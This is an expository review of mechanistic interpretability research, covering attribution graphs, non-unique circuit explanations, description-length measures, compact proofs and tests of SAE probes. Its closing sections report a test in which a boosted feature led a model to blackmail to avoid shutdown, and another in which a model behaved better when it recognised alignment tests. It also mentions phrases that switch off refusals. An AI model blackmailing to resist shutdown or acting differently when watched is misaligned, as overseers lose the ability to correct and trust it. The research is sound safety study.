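When Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", the graph shows "Dallas" features activating "Texas" features, which combine with "capital" features to produce "Austin". It also shows a shortcut from "Dallas" directly to "Austin". Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened "Texas" but left the features for naming a capital largely unaffected, as expected from the graph. Lindsey and colleagues then suppressed "Texas" and activated the "California" features from a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is essentially an interchange intervention. Swapping in places that are not US states sometimes required a stronger intervention, possibly because those features fit less naturally into the circuit.

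Some interventions had unexpected results. For 36 + 59, the graph shows one path for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the sum. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a final 6, the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 and 9 in the last place. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a final 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91. The graph showed which digit would change, but not reliably its new value.

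The exact match in step 3 is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the correction terms guarantee it. Without them, the largest replacement for a smaller, 18-layer model agreed with the original's most likely next token on 50% of test prompts, which were chosen to exclude easy ones. Ameisen and colleagues also compared the influences in their graphs with the effects of interventions. For the influence of one feature on another, the rank correlation was 0.72, so the graphs are informative about which features affect which. When they disturbed both the corrected replacement and the original, the effects one layer later pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means identical directions), but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers.

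Some of the mismatch comes from making the graphs easier to read. Letting features write to many layers shortens the average path from input to output to 2.3 steps, compared with 3.7 for transcoders that handle one layer at a time. In one prompt about Copenhagen, this replaced a seven-step path with features in the first layer. If the original model reinforces "Copenhagen" through several layers, the shorter path is an inaccurate description of the mechanism.

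Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This estimate is their own judgement, not a score on a test such as interchange intervention accuracy. They add that even the successes capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms, and that their published examples are a biased sample. If the standard is an unbroken causal chain, the correction terms and the copied attention patterns are both gaps.

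Later work has filled some of these gaps. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* announced software for drawing the graphs for models with public weights. In July, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) addressed attention by breaking down each head's attention score into contributions from pairs of features, one at each of the two positions involved. For example, Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally", and the old graph showed only that it copied the name from earlier in the text. Kamath and colleagues found heads that attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When they removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" feature from selected heads' calculations, the model predicted other aunts' names.

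That experiment required changing roughly 3–10% of the model's heads. Preventing the other heads from adjusting cut that number by more than half, which suggests that some heads compensate for others. A circuit that left out these backups would be incomplete. The method also cannot automatically show why a head ignores particular words.

Anthropic's team has since shifted its priorities from a full account of networks' mechanisms to work likely to help with safety within 18 months (Lindsey 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Google DeepMind's team announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. These decisions are about where effort is most useful and don't show that a full account is impossible.

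### Many explanations for one small network

An explanation that passes a strict causal test may not be the only one that does. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, checked this on networks small enough to search exhaustively. One of them has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. XOR can be built from simpler logic gates in several ways, including "(a or b) and not (a and b)" and "(a and not b) or (b and not a)".

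They started by listing circuits. For each one, they deleted the rest of the network and checked whether the circuit still computed XOR. They found 85 circuits that did so perfectly. They then listed every way of reading each circuit's neurons as logic gates consistent with the activations, and found 45,543 readings in all, an average of 535.8 per circuit. They also worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and searching for neurons that could represent each algorithm's variables. They found 159 ways to match neurons to variables with an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%, including some for each algorithm.

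A single neuron can have several readings because the researcher chooses where to divide its activations into 0 and 1. If a neuron adds two binary inputs, its value is 0, 1 or 2. Putting the cutoff between 0 and 1 makes it an "or" gate, and putting it between 1 and 2 makes it an "and" gate. Both readings follow from the neuron holding the sum, so they conflict less than they seem to. Some of the 45,543 readings may therefore result from forcing continuous values into two categories, but that wouldn't explain why 85 different circuits work.

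The problem grew with network size. As Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when they started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when they started from algorithms. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. These counts are underestimates because the search skipped circuits that included most of the network. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but the reduction stopped being significant beyond four gates.

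Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. Its last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. Preferring the simplest explanation did not narrow the candidates to one in their experiments, and they doubt that one extra node is a good reason to reject a very different explanation. Nobody has counted the valid explanations for a behaviour of a large language model. They argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in models that large should show why.

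### When the alignment map solves the task

A third adding network shows how a wrong algorithm can get a perfect score. It copies a, b and c into three neurons and then adds all three at once. If a researcher treats the neurons for a and b together as the variable S and swaps both values between runs, the output always changes as "add a and b, then add c" predicts. But "add b and c, then add a" also gets 100%, and so does the version that starts with a and c. The network never adds just two of the numbers, so in each case that addition happens only in the researcher's translation from neurons to variables.

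Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved a much more general result. If the alignment map can be any reversible function, then any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that solves it, at least for swaps between runs on real inputs. The theorem has five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed, as texts can.
- Each layer keeps all the information about the input.
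- Each layer can produce every possible output, given suitable activations.
- The network has enough neurons and layers to match the order of the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

Roughly, a map with unlimited complexity can recover the input from the activations, compute the algorithm's answer, and produce new activations that make the rest of the network give that answer. The theorem doesn't apply to network BC because the network violates the second assumption. Once it has added b and c, its neurons no longer determine either number. Sutter and colleagues argue that real language models come close to keeping all the information about their inputs.

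The theorem shows only that such a map exists, so the researchers also tried to learn maps from data. One experiment used a small network that receives two pairs of vectors and decides whether the pairs are both equal or both unequal. With linear maps, accuracy fell sharply in the third layer, which suggested that the network held the results of the separate comparisons in its early layers. With more complex, nonlinear maps, accuracy was close to perfect in every layer. It was above 80% even in an untrained network with random weights.

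The other main experiment used language models with 31 million to 410 million weights and sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". The proposed algorithm checks the order in which the names appear and then picks one. Nonlinear maps reached 100% accuracy on untrained models of every size. They also matched the algorithm, though less accurately, to trained models with 31 million and 70 million weights, which never learn the task. In the largest model, which starts to learn the task around training step 3,000, a complex map was almost perfect from the start of training. The accuracy of a linear map rose roughly in step with the model's own performance.

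These results don't show that every complex map is misleading. In one other set-up, Sutter and colleagues tested the map on sentences with different names from those used to find it, and the map failed. A map that had captured how the model handles names in general should have worked on new ones, so this is a useful check, and it takes little work.

### Equivalent theories and rival mechanisms

A physicist might accept several correct explanations of the same system. The Ising model on a square grid with coupling K has a counterpart with coupling K*, where tanh K* = e^(−2K). If K is 1, then K* is 0.136. Nearly all the spins align in the first model, and they are close to random in the second. Yet an exact formula converts the free energy of one into that of the other, so physicists use whichever makes a calculation easier. Méloux and colleagues give a similar example from classical mechanics,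 whose Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations describe a system in different terms but make the same predictions.

This reply requires an exact translation between the descriptions. The copying network nearly has one, since its three algorithms are all coarse-grained versions of "copy the numbers, then add them all". The 85 XOR circuits are harder to reconcile. If one circuit includes a neuron that another leaves out, and both are presented as complete, they imply different predictions about the effect of deleting that neuron from the intact network. The experiment is easy to do and would show that at least one of them is wrong.

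A mechanist would therefore reply that researchers should keep intervening but limit the maps they allow. Méloux and colleagues suggest a return to the full theory of causal abstraction, under which researchers have to account for all the network's states and justify whatever they leave out. Limiting researchers to linear maps would remove many of the spurious matches that Sutter and colleagues found. But this limit is justified only if the network stores the relevant information linearly, which is part of what the researcher wants to find out. Sutter and colleagues find the linear results more convincing but admit that they cannot formally justify this preference. Their linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so even linear maps may partly learn the task.

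Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that each network has just one ideal explanation, stated in terms of the network's internal structure. Even if they are right, several explanations might pass a test that uses a limited set of interventions, and researchers would then need another way to rank those explanations.

How much this matters depends on the observables. If they include only outputs, networks AB and BC have the same description, and there is no reason to prefer one XOR circuit to another, since any of the 85 circuits is enough to predict the XOR network's output. If they include the effects of particular interventions, two accounts are equivalent only when they agree on those effects to within the error budget. For example, disabling the XOR network by deleting one neuron requires knowing which neuron the intact network depends on, and running the circuits separately doesn't reveal that.

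## Measuring how much the description compresses

Dozens of explanations can all pass tests by intervention, as the 85 circuits for XOR did. One way to choose among them is by length. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible patterns of 1,000 yes-or-no answers but fewer than 2¹⁰¹ descriptions of 100 bits or less, so fewer than one pattern in 2⁸⁹⁹ has a description that short. Someone who finds such a short description has almost certainly found a regularity rather than a coincidence.

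Length alone would favour "the answer is always no", so researchers also charge for mistakes. *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (2025) states the usual principle, which is to choose the hypothesis H that minimises

|H| + |D:H|

Here |H| is the number of bits needed to state the hypothesis H, and |D:H| is the number needed to state the data D to someone who already has H. Their sum is the description length, and information theorists call this way of calculating it a two-part code.

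Suppose a network receives two whole numbers, a and b, each from 1 to 32, and should output yes only if a is larger. It gets three of the 1,024 possible pairs wrong. A table of its outputs takes one bit per pair. Suppose also that the rule "yes if a > b" takes 20 bits to write down. Giving the number of exceptions takes about 10 bits, and identifying each one takes another 10, because 1,024 is 2¹⁰.

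| Description | Explanation | What it gets wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table of all answers | 1,024 bits | 0 bits | 1,024 bits |
| Yes if a > b | 20 bits | 40 bits | 60 bits |
| Yes if a > b, except when b is above 28 and a = b + 1 | 35 bits | 10 bits | 45 bits |

The extra clause in the last row takes 15 bits and saves the 30 bits needed to name three exceptions. With only one exception it would not be worth including, and with 100 or more unexplained exceptions the table would be shorter than the simple rule plus its list of exceptions. An error budget sets a maximum for errors, whereas this code adds bits to the description for each one. But it adds the same number of bits whether the mistake is dangerous or harmless.

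### Sparse autoencoders as codes

In *Interpretability as Compression*, Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024) apply the code to sparse autoencoders by imagining someone sending a network's activations to a friend. The sender transmits the dictionary of features once and then, for each token, which features are active and how strongly. If L₀ of the D features are active and each strength takes B bits, sending a token's activations takes at most about L₀ × (B + log₂ D) bits.

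One SAE for GPT-2 has 25,000 features, of which 65 are active at a time. Identifying the active features and giving each one's strength in 7 bits takes 1,405 bits per token, compared with 5,376 for sending the layer's 768 activations directly at 7 bits each. This comparison somewhat overstates the compression, because the SAE's reconstruction captures only 93% of the variance. It also leaves out the dictionary, which contains 19.2 million numbers. At 7 bits each, they add 134 million bits, so the SAE saves bits overall only after about 34,000 tokens.

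A dictionary with one entry for every possible text of 128 tokens would describe each text with a single active feature, which is as sparse as possible. Naming that feature takes 1,999 bits. Ayonrinde and colleagues put the total at 13,993 bits, apparently because they multiplied by the 7 bits for the feature's strength instead of adding them, as their formula does. The formula gives 2,006 bits, which is still more than 1,405, so the sparsest description is not the shortest.

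Description length is also a way to judge combined features such as "blue square". Suppose two features are each active on 10% of tokens. If they are independent, encoding them separately takes 0.94 bits per token on average, and giving their combination its own feature raises this to 0.95. If they occur together on 8% of tokens, the combined feature lowers the average from 0.94 to 0.69. SAE training favours the combined feature in both cases.

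Ayonrinde and colleagues also trained SAEs on images of handwritten digits and compared SAEs that had the same reconstruction error. Narrow SAEs learned small fragments of digits, and very wide ones learned nearly complete digits. The shortest description came from an SAE of intermediate width, whose features looked like pen strokes.

### Splitting the weights into simple parts

Some researchers prefer to compress the weights that perform a computation rather than the activations that result from it. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method that splits a network's weights into components that add up to the original weights. It looks for the simplest possible components, with as few as possible needed for any one input. The method recovered the known mechanisms of three toy networks. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (June 2025) introduced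 a version that scales better and tests which components an input needs by partly removing components at random.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (April 2026) extended the approach to a whole language model, with four layers and 67 million weights, in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. They split its 24 matrices, which contain about 28 million of the weights, into parts that each read one direction in the activations and write to one other. About 10,000 parts ended up in use, and a typical token needed 205 of them. Together, these parts contain between 15 and 38 million numbers, so the decomposition doesn't make the description of the whole network much shorter, if at all. It does shorten the description of how the network processes any single token, which involves only 2% of the parts.

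Someone could make a decomposition of this kind look simple by inventing, for each training text, a component that produces the right output for that text and no other. Each text would then need just one component, but the set would be a lookup table with no relation to how the network works. Bushnaq and colleagues exclude such tables with a stricter condition: the output must stay the same when any combination of the unneeded components is removed, wholly or partly. Invented components would fail because leaving some of them in place would interfere with the others. During training, the method searches for the removals that change the output most.

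The published decomposition only partly meets this condition. The original model's loss is 2.71. Keeping only the parts rated as needed for each token raises it to 2.94, which the original reached after 12% of its training. After 20 steps of searching for damaging removals, the output probabilities differed moderately from the original's, with a KL divergence of 0.83 (zero means identical). After 320 steps, the divergence was 40, so the output bore almost no relation to the original's.

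Bushnaq and colleagues also concede that a short list of weights is only a substitute for a short account of the computation, because it leaves out how the parts interact at the nonlinear steps. They suggest that a future version of their method could rank parts by how much they affect the output. One decomposition could then give a short, rough description or a longer, more accurate one, much as a physicist can move the cutoff of an effective theory.

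### Surprise accounting

Someone might know exactly what a network does and still want to know why. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* scores explanations of this kind with the formula

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation

Both terms are in bits. The first counts the free choices in the explanation, such as patterns that hold for no apparent reason. The second measures how unlikely the behaviour would still be by chance, given the explanation.

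ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates that has eight inputs and outputs TRUE for all 256 combinations of them. "Always TRUE" is a short and accurate description, but it doesn't show which property of the circuit is responsible. Explanations that refer to the gates do better:

1. Without an explanation, each output is as surprising as a coin landing heads, so the total is 256 bits.
2. The last gate is an OR, which gives TRUE for three-quarters of random inputs. Noticing that it is an OR and not an AND costs 1 bit. The remaining surprise is 256 × log₂(4/3), or 106 bits, for a total of 107.
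3. The circuit has two halves, and the NOT gates in one half match those in the other in a regular pattern. This costs 15 more bits and raises the chance of TRUE to 78%. The total is still about 107 bits.
4. Wherever one half has an AND, the other has an OR, which costs another 7 bits to state. One half is therefore exactly the negation of the other, and "X or not X" is always true. No surprise remains, and the total is 23 bits.

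The third step barely lowers the total, but it makes the fourth possible. A researcher who judged each discovery by its immediate effect on the total might have abandoned the right explanation partway through.

### Compact proofs

Another approach turns an explanation into a proof that the network is accurate. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) score the explanation by the length of the proof and by how close the accuracy it guarantees is to the true accuracy. They trained 151 transformers, each with one layer and one attention head, from different random starting points to return the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. On average, the networks answered 99.92% of the 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs correctly.

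Each proof consists of a program and an argument. The program calculates a figure from a network's weights, and the argument establishes that any network's true accuracy is at least that figure. Because the argument is short, Gross and colleagues measure the length of a proof by the number of arithmetic operations in a run of the program. They devised 102 proof strategies and tried each one on every network.

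The shorter proofs rely on the explanation that the attention head attends to large numbers and copies whatever it attends to. Raising a number by 1 multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4, so a number that is 5 below the maximum gets roughly 1/480 as much attention as the maximum. The table shows four of the strategies, with the proved accuracy averaged over the 151 networks.

| Proof | Operations | Accuracy proved | Unexplained dimensions |
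|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ | 0.9992 | 2³⁰ |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 0.9531 | 2¹⁴ |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 0.702 | 2¹³ |
| Sub-cubic, simplified attention | 2²² | 0.675 | 2¹² |

The brute-force proof runs the network on every input and needs no interpretation.

The cubic proof relies on the head's output being a weighted average of what it reads, which means that a network that answers certain simpler inputs correctly must also get mixtures of them right. For the input 5, 40, 9, 12, the simpler inputs keep the maximum, 40, and the last number, 12, and fill the other places using at most one further number, either 5 or 9. If the network gets all of these right, it gets the original right. The order of the numbers hardly affects the network, so the researchers can assume the worst order for each case without losing much. The number of cases is then on the order of 64 cubed, even for longer lists.

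In *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*, Gross told Filan that this step needs only the insight that the network gets the right answer by attending to a single number. That insight alone makes the proof about four million times shorter, while lowering the guarantee by 4.6 percentage points. Brute force could check only four inputs with the same 2²⁵ operations.

The sub-cubic proof can't check every combination of three numbers, so it relies on more of the explanation. How much attention a number gets depends on its size and hardly at all on the last number in the list. Gross and colleagues can therefore group all the numbers well below the maximum and assume the worst about what the head copies from them. They also have to take worst cases for different parts of the network separately, even if those cases never occur together. To limit how much this weakens the bound, they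 split some quantities into an average and deviations from it, and take the worst case only for the deviations. Without this split, the proved accuracy falls from 0.702 to 0.349.

The sub-cubic proof is 16 times shorter than the cubic one, but it guarantees an accuracy 25 percentage points lower, even though the networks' actual accuracy is unchanged. The guarantee is weaker because the proof must use the worst case for whatever the explanation leaves out, and these unexplained errors accumulate. ARC also analysed this task, approximating the errors instead of bounding them, and got much closer to the true accuracy, though without a guarantee.

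Unexplained dimensionality, the last column of the table, is the number of quantities someone would still have to measure to describe the network's behaviour fully, assuming the proof is right about the network's structure. For brute force, these are the scores of 64 possible answers for each of 64⁴ inputs, or 2³⁰ numbers. The parts of the network used in the cubic proof are three tables of 64 × 64 numbers and two of 64 × 4, or 12,800 numbers, which is consistent with the reported 2¹⁴. The proof in the last row also replaces the main attention table with a single pattern based on the size of each number. This pattern is around 620 times as strong as the next strongest. Across the strategies, shorter proofs tended to leave fewer dimensions unexplained.

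The guarantees also reflect how faithful the explanation is. The explanation was more accurate for networks whose attention was closer to a single pattern, and among the 151 networks, these tended to get better guarantees from proofs of the same length. Gross and colleagues acknowledge, though, that the proofs gave them no qualitatively new insight into the networks.

### Later proofs

Compact proofs can help decide between rival explanations. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) studied networks that had learned to combine permutations, and converted several explanations of these same networks into proofs. The paper's own explanation gave tighter guarantees with shorter proofs than the earlier explanations did.

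The four-number network contains attention but no ordinary neurons, which are harder to compress because they are nonlinear. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied networks that add two numbers, a and b, on a clock with 59 hours. Earlier researchers had described the neurons' inputs and outputs, but had checked the step between them only by trying every input. Yip and colleagues found that the neurons together approximate an integral. Each neuron contributes the area of a thin rectangle under a curve, and the rectangles add up to a score proportional to cos(k(a + b − c)), where k is a frequency the network uses. The score is highest when the candidate answer c equals a + b on the clock. This explanation let them bound the neuron layer's error without running all 3,481 pairs of inputs, using a number of operations proportional to the layer's number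 of weights.

All these proofs required a person to study the network and write a strategy for it. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) sets out a general procedure that starts from a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that describes several layers with one set of features. For a language model with 33 million weights, the guarantee was vacuous (no better than no proof) for the whole model, but not for a single layer of neurons. Much of the difficulty comes from features that act on the same neuron at once. Penalising this overlap during the crosscoder's training made the features easier to treat separately. When only the strongest feature was kept at each neuron, the penalised crosscoder retained 63% of its performance in one layer, compared with 10% for an ordinary one.

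### Short files and the choice of language

The objection that a zip file is short but explains nothing also applies to counting weights. *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* points out that a network could in principle store an entire collection of texts in the digits of a single weight.

In the interview with Filan, Gross partly answers this objection by distinguishing between compressing the weights and compressing the record of running the network on every input. A compact proof shortens that record, whereas someone with a zipped copy of the weights still has to unpack it and do all the runs. A crosscoder can also shorten the record, even if it has more features than the network has neurons. Gross counts only the time it takes to check a proof, not the time spent finding it.

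The length of a description also depends on the language it is written in. The rule "yes if a > b" took 20 bits assuming the language has a short symbol for "greater than". In a language with only AND, OR and NOT, it would take many more. For any two general-purpose programming languages, a standard theorem limits the difference in length between the shortest descriptions to a fixed amount, the length of a program that translates between the languages. A difference of a few thousand bits hardly matters in a description of a billion bits, but it could easily change which of two XOR circuits that differ by one neuron has the shorter description. People who compare short explanations therefore need to agree on a language first. It should also be one their readers know, since an explanation that mentions Fourier transforms is short only for someone who doesn't need the definition.

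### The floor set by memorised facts

Some of what a language model has learned cannot be compressed. The name of France's capital cannot be worked out from the names of other capitals, so a complete description of a model that has memorised them all must include the list.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured how much patternless data a model can hold. They trained GPT-style transformers on random sequences and calculated how many bits each trained model saved in describing its training data. The saving grew with the amount of data until it levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. Doubling the precision of the weights from 16 bits to 32 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83.

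The figure depends heavily on the experimental set-up. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li found about 2 bits per weight using invented biographies, so *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 4. But *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) repeated the random-data measurement on small transformers and found only about 0.8.

At 3.6 bits per weight, a model with 8 billion weights could hold 3.6 gigabytes of random facts. The weights take up 16 gigabytes at 16-bit precision. If the model were full of random facts, no complete description of it could be much smaller than a quarter of the size of its weights. A model trained on ordinary text also uses its weights for general patterns, so the minimum size of a complete description should be lower.

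In the newest study, *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (October 2026), Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues dispute the idea that capacity grows in proportion to the number of weights. They trained one-layer transformers on between 45 and 49,920 random facts, with far more training than earlier studies and a careful search for the best settings. The smallest width that could memorise all the facts grew only with the logarithm of their number. This result does not remove the floor, however, because it leaves out the embedding table, which stores a list of numbers for every entity and grew with the number of facts, and because no network can store more bits than its weights contain.

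A defender of compression can reply that a theory doesn't have to explain its inputs. Newton's laws don't determine where the planets are today, so astronomers measure the positions and use the laws to calculate where the planets will be next year. An account of a language model could likewise explain how the model retrieves and combines facts, and take the facts themselves as inputs, listed in a table. ARC similarly accepts a lookup table as an explanation of memorised facts if no other explanation has a lower total surprise.

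How well this reply works depends on the observable. A company predicting how often its model refuses dangerous requests probably doesn't need to know which capitals the model has memorised. But if the model has also memorised a phrase that switches off its refusals, that phrase is another entry in the table, and a prediction that leaves out the table fails whenever someone uses the phrase. Anyone who sets the table aside has to show that its entries affect only the answers that report them, which could mean examining a great many of them.

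### The local learning coefficient

Singular learning theory, founded by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe, offers a measure of a network's effective size that doesn't require an explanation of the network. It concerns how precisely the weights have to be set. Take all the settings near the trained weights that raise the loss by less than ε. As ε shrinks, the volume of this region shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ, and the exponent λ is the local learning coefficient. If the network has d weights and the loss curves upwards in every direction, λ is d/2, so 2λ serves as an effective number of weights. With two weights, it can take several values:

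| Loss near the minimum | Volume shrinks as | λ | Effective weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| w₁² + w₂² | ε | 1 | 2 |
| w₁² + w₂⁴ | ε^(3/4) | 3/4 | 1.5 |
| w₁² | ε^(1/2) | 1/2 | 1 |

In the second row, w₁ must stay within ε^(1/2) of zero and w₂ within ε^(1/4), and multiplying the two gives ε^(3/4). In the third row, w₂ has no effect. The curvature of the loss at the minimum is zero along w₂ in both rows, so a ranking by curvature, such as one from the Fisher matrix, is the same for both.

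ARC's ten-weight network has directions like the one in the third row. Doubling the weights into neuron P from the input and from Q, and halving the weights from P to Q and to the scores, leaves both scores unchanged. The same is true for Q. With these two rescalings, at most eight combinations of the ten weights can affect the scores, so λ is at most 4, whereas simply counting the weights would give 5.

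The coefficient also fits into a two-part code. With n training examples, specifying the weights precisely enough takes about λ log₂ n bits, and this length replaces |H|. For a million examples, it is 20 bits for the loss in the first row and 10 for the loss in the third.

Researchers estimate λ by letting the weights move randomly around their trained values and measuring how much the loss rises on average. A low estimate suggests a network is simpler than its number of weights implies, but it does not identify the simpler description. Both memorised facts and general rules raise λ, and its value depends on the data used to calculate the loss.

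## Testing whether the description predicts behaviour

A short description that has matched a network's inner workings in every test so far can still fail on the next input. Suppose a researcher claims that a language model refuses a request whenever a "danger" feature exceeds a certain level. This claim leads to four kinds of prediction, listed roughly from easiest to hardest.

| Kind of forecast | Example | Usual score | Baseline to beat |
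|---|---|---|---|
| New inputs of the same kind | Which of tomorrow's requests the model will refuse | Share of correct forecasts | Always guessing the more common outcome |
| Results of interventions | Turning the feature down makes the model comply | How often the predicted change occurs | An equally large change in a random direction |
| Unfamiliar inputs | Whether the model refuses requests disguised in a new way | Share correct on separately collected data | A simple classifier trained on the same examples |
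| Behaviour nobody has observed | A certain phrase switches off refusals | Whether anyone then finds the behaviour | Investigators who lack the description |

A prediction score means little without a baseline. If the model refuses 95% of the test requests, always predicting a refusal is right 95% of the time. Even a feature that beats this baseline may only correlate with refusals, so intervening on the feature is a harder test. Testing on unfamiliar inputs can show that a description holds only under familiar conditions. Similarly, pairs of nearly equal numbers show where "subtraction" fails as a description of ARC's trained ten-weight network.

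Forecasts of the last kind are the hardest to score, because each gives only a single hit or miss. Failing to find a behaviour is also weak evidence that it doesn't exist, especially if it would be too rare to appear in ordinary testing. Scaling laws predict the loss of models not yet trained, but they don't predict how those models will behave.

### Sparse autoencoders against linear probes

A linear probe is a detector that computes a weighted sum of a layer's activations, with weights fitted to labelled examples. Researchers can also fit a probe that uses only a few features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE). In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared the two kinds of probe. They expected the SAE probes to do better on unfamiliar inputs, since a probe that can use every activation has more opportunity to pick up accidental patterns in its training data.

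The task was to detect harmful intent in prompts to Gemma 2 9B, a chat model with 9 billion weights. The 4,046 training prompts were a mix of dangerous requests and ordinary instructions. Smith and colleagues added jailbreaks, which are texts meant to defeat a model's safety training, to some of the dangerous requests. They made others harmless by changing the question, for example to ask only how many words the request contained. The test on unfamiliar inputs used 3,850 prompts from other collections, with jailbreaks and harmless variations that were not used to train the probes.

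The score was the AUROC, the probability that a detector rates a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect detector gets 1. The ordinary linear probe scored 1.0 on prompts like those in training and 0.999 on the unfamiliar ones. The best single SAE feature could not fit the training data. Probes with about 20 features fitted it and did well on new prompts of the same kind, but they did clearly worse on the unfamiliar ones. The researchers had predicted the opposite. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

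Part of the problem is that the SAE loses information. Smith and colleagues also trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations. On familiar prompts, these probes scored only 0.002 lower than probes trained on the original activations, but on unfamiliar prompts they scored 0.048 lower. Tests on familiar prompts alone would have suggested that the lost information hardly mattered.

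The SAE did help reveal a flaw in the data. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks, because only the harmless collection contained questions. Smith and colleagues removed this and other accidental differences before the comparison, which probably helped the linear probe too.

The experiment counts against SAEs as detectors, but it isn't quite a test of whether they predict the model's behaviour. Smith and colleagues labelled a prompt harmful even if its jailbreak worked, so a perfect probe still wouldn't predict which prompts the model refuses. They also came to doubt that even an ideal SAE should have performed best, because "harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of a few of the model's concepts, and a good dictionary would contain features for accidental patterns as well as for the real signal.

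*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, a parallel study from 2025, found that SAE probes outperformed simpler methods on some datasets, but adding them to a combination of simpler methods gave no consistent improvement. Simpler methods could also find accidental patterns in the data. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested SAEs on synthetic data whose true features they knew, and the SAEs recovered only 9% of those features.

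The narrower claim that SAEs are useful for generating hypotheses has held up better. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about his team's work at Google DeepMind, Nanda reports that SAEs do worse than simpler methods at finding known concepts but are good at suggesting explanations nobody has thought of. A comparison with probes can't measure this second use, because training a probe requires already knowing what to look for.

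### Predicting which features steer a model

Researchers usually label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly and the words it directly promotes. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (May 2026) examined whether this information predicts the results of interventions. In one example, two features both responded to the word "green" and promoted words related to green, and both were active when a model read a question about the colour of grass. Suppressing one changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", while suppressing the other had no effect.

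The two features differed in what they influence. Anthropic's researchers ranked each feature's downstream connections by the weights between features, adjusted for how often the features are active together. The feature that changed the answer connected to others for naming colours, including one for saying "green". The other connected to features for writing colours as computer codes, which suggested that it would matter for a different question. It did matter when the researchers asked for the code for green. With this feature suppressed, the model gave the code for blue.

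They then assembled ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature changed the model's answer to a given prompt. Claude Opus 4.7, a language model, ranked the candidates in each group using different information. A score of 0 means it always ranked the right feature first, and 1 means it always ranked that feature last.

| Information about each feature | Score | Equivalent average place among five |
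|---|---|---|
| None (random order) | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| Texts that activate it | 0.457 | 2.8 |
| Those texts and the words it promotes | 0.446 | 2.8 |
| Those texts and its downstream connections | 0.381 | 2.5 |
| All three | 0.355 | 2.4 |

With the usual descriptions, the forecasts were barely better than chance. Downstream connections improved the forecasts, but the test had only ten groups. Moving the right feature from last to first in one group would change the average by 0.1, about as much as the whole improvement from the first description to the last. Anthropic presents the work as preliminary.

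In a more serious case, the method also picked out, from several features related to desperation, the only one connected to features about acting on desperation and not just discussing it. Strengthening that feature made Claude Haiku 4.5 resort to blackmail in a test scenario where it faced shutdown. None of the other candidates had this effect.

### Proxy tasks

Results like these changed how some researchers measure progress. Neel Nanda and seven colleagues set out the pragmatic position in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* on 1 December 2025. They start from a goal that would help make very capable future AI safe, such as stopping models from behaving differently when they are being tested. Nobody can experiment on future models, so they choose a proxy task that they can measure on a current model and that should indicate progress towards the goal. They try the simplest methods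 first and develop new ones only if those fail.

Nanda and colleagues' main example is a safety test of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model misbehaved in 0% of Anthropic's alignment tests, apparently because it had become better at recognising them. Researchers took the difference in activations between two contrasting prompts and subtracted it while the model ran. This made the model less likely to treat the situation as a test, and its rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8%. More elaborate methods, including sparse autoencoders, did no better. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that it is difficult to check whether an intervention reveals behaviour the model was hiding or causes it as a side effect.

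Nanda and colleagues regret spending much of 2024 trying to make SAEs reconstruct activations more accurately. A perfect reconstruction would have been valuable, but they had no way to tell what reducing the error without eliminating it would allow anyone to do. In physics terms, they had an error but no observable to which it applied. They conclude that even ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer networks should be judged by their results on tasks.

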